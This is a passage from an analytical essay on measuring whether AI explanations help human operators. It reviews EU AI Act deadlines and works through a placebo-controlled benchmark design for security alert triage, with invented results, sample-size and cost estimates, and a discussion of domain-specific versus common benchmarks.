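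The requirements do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The requirements will now apply to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and to high-risk AI systems built into products from 2 August 2028. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that one aim of the delay was to give companies access to the necessary standards and guidelines first; those standards may yet specify tests.

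Many operators' systems may fall outside these rules. Annex III includes AI used as a safety component in running electricity, gas and water supplies or critical digital infrastructure. But in the 2024 text, components used only for cybersecurity do not count as safety components, and the entry on credit scoring excludes fraud detection. Articles 13 and 14 could therefore cover a model in a grid control room but probably not the one that raised the clerk's alert.

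The international specification ISO/IEC TS 6254, published in 2025, describes ways to meet different groups' needs for explanations over an AI system's life. It is voluntary guidance, so companies have no deadline to comply, and it sets no pass mark.

### A worked design for alert triage

A benchmark could combine shared measures with cases and measures specific to one domain. *Maxplain* (Deb, 2023) took a similar approach, using one framework with different questions for different uses, but tested it on online workers. The following design, which uses invented numbers, is for tier-1 analysts at several security centres.

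The centres contribute 240 old alerts with known outcomes, divided into 12 sets of 20. Every set has the same mix:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real attack | 4 | 2 |
| Harmless activity | 11 | 3 |

Attacks and AI mistakes are deliberately more common here than in a real queue. Two investigators independently determine each outcome without seeing the AI's recommendation.

Each analyst receives three sets at random and closes or escalates every alert. All the analysts see the same recommendation and score, and can open the same logs. One group sees nothing else. A second group also sees a placebo that has the same layout as the explanation but contains irrelevant facts, such as the seconds in the login time. The third group also sees the real explanation.

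Tier-2 analysts would need a separate test, in which they trace how an intruder got in and which machines the attack affected. The centres should report the two tiers' results separately, since an average could hide that an explanation helps one tier and hinders the other.

Every domain would use the same core measures and add its own:

| | Common core | Added for alert triage |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | Share of right outputs accepted, and share of wrong outputs accepted | Missed attacks and needless escalations, weighted by their cost |
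| Time | Seconds per case | Alerts still unread at the end of a session |
| Ratings | One fixed statement each for clarity, relevance and actionability | Okada and colleagues' criteria, applied to the analyst's handover note |
| Fidelity | Deletion score, with a published rule for replacing inputs | Whether the explanation describes the right log entries |

An optical network team would keep the middle column and replace the last one, for example with the number of good light paths its engineers wrongly rejected.

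The core measures also let each centre adjust the results to its own AI's accuracy. Suppose the trial produced these results:

| | Recommendation only | Placebo | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted | 84% | 88% | 90% |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 50% | 58% | 46% |
| Correct decisions if the AI is right 75% of the time | 75.5% | 76.5% | 81.0% |
| Correct decisions if the AI is right 95% of the time | 82.3% | 85.7% | 88.2% |

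When the AI is 95% accurate, the explanation improves decisions by 5.9 points over the recommendation alone, but the placebo also produces 3.4 of those points. Much of the benefit at that centre would come from analysts agreeing more often with an AI that is nearly always right. Without the placebo group, the managers would attribute the whole benefit to the explanation's content. The adjustment assumes that acceptance rates stay the same when the AI makes fewer mistakes, and each centre would have to check this.

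### What it would cost

The earlier estimate of about 1,200 decisions per group to detect a 5-point gain treats the decisions as independent. To allow for differences between analysts who each make m decisions, researchers should multiply it by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here ρ is the share of the variation in decisions that comes from differences between analysts. If analysts' accuracy typically varies by about 6 points, ρ is about 0.02. If each analyst makes 60 decisions, the multiplier is 1 + 59 × 0.02 = 2.18. Each group therefore needs about 2,600 decisions, or 44 analysts, and the three groups need 132.

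At three minutes per alert, roughly what ContextBuddy's participants took, each analyst would work for three hours, plus an hour for instructions and questionnaires. If everyone's time costs $100 an hour, the budget is:

| Task | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Two investigators spend an hour each on every alert | 480 | $48,000 |
| Someone replaces names and addresses, at half an hour per alert | 120 | $12,000 |
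| 132 analysts take part for four hours each | 528 | $52,800 |

A team working alone would pay $112,800. If five teams shared the cases, each would pay $64,800. Few centres have 132 analysts, so the teams would probably have to share participants as well.

The centres could manage with about 60 analysts if each one worked under all three conditions, because differences in skill would mostly cancel out. But working under one condition could then affect how analysts perform under the next, which is why Haag excluded such studies.

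### Weak points

If the cases leaked, developers could tune their explanations to the alerts and outcomes, and a language model trained on the published answers could reveal them. An independent organisation could keep the cases private and run the tests itself. It would also have to stop analysts from seeing an alert twice. With 12 sets of cases and three used per test, an analyst could take part four times before the cases ran out.

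The data would also become outdated as attackers change their methods and companies replace their software. Replacing a quarter of the alerts each year would cost about $15,000 at the rates above. Easier new alerts would raise scores even if explanations had not improved, so the organisers should keep some old alerts for comparison.

The investigators would be most likely to agree on clear cases. If the organisers dropped every alert the investigators disagreed about, they would remove the ambiguous ones, which analysts may most need help with.

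Fixing the AI's recommendations allows a fair comparison of SHAP with LIME, since both explain the same model, but not of either with an AI agent that searches the logs and makes its own recommendations. If analysts did better with the agent, the reason could be its accuracy, its explanations or both. To find out, the organisers would have to compare each agent's recommendations with and without its explanations, which would take two more groups of 44 analysts.

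### What would decide between them

Supporters of a common benchmark need the best explanation in one domain to be the best in others too. Supporters of domain frameworks need the order to change between domains but stay much the same within each one. Researchers could test both claims by taking the same explanation formats to several workplaces. Suppose these were the gains in correct decisions over the AI's recommendation alone, in percentage points (the numbers are invented):

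| | Security centre A | Security centre B | Optical network | Power plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | +1 | +2 | +6 | +5 |
| Similar past case | +6 | +5 | +2 | +1 |

Past cases are better at both security centres, while attributions are better for the network and the plant. That would support a framework for each domain. If past cases had been better everywhere, a single benchmark would be enough to choose between these formats. If the results had differed between the two security centres, even a framework for security would be too general, and each centre would have to run its own tests.

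The existing studies of operators can't settle this because they rarely tested the same formats in more than one workplace. Even if they had, with 44 people in each group, researchers could reliably detect a change between two workplaces only if one format's lead over the other shifted by at least about 7 points. In the table, the lead of past cases shifts by 9 points between centre A and the optical network, but by only 2 between the two security centres.

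Finding 44 control-room operators for every group would be hard, given that the Boxberg study interviewed five. Researchers could start with two large security centres, where participants are easier to find. If the centres' results differed sharply, there would be little point in writing a framework for the whole domain before finding out why.
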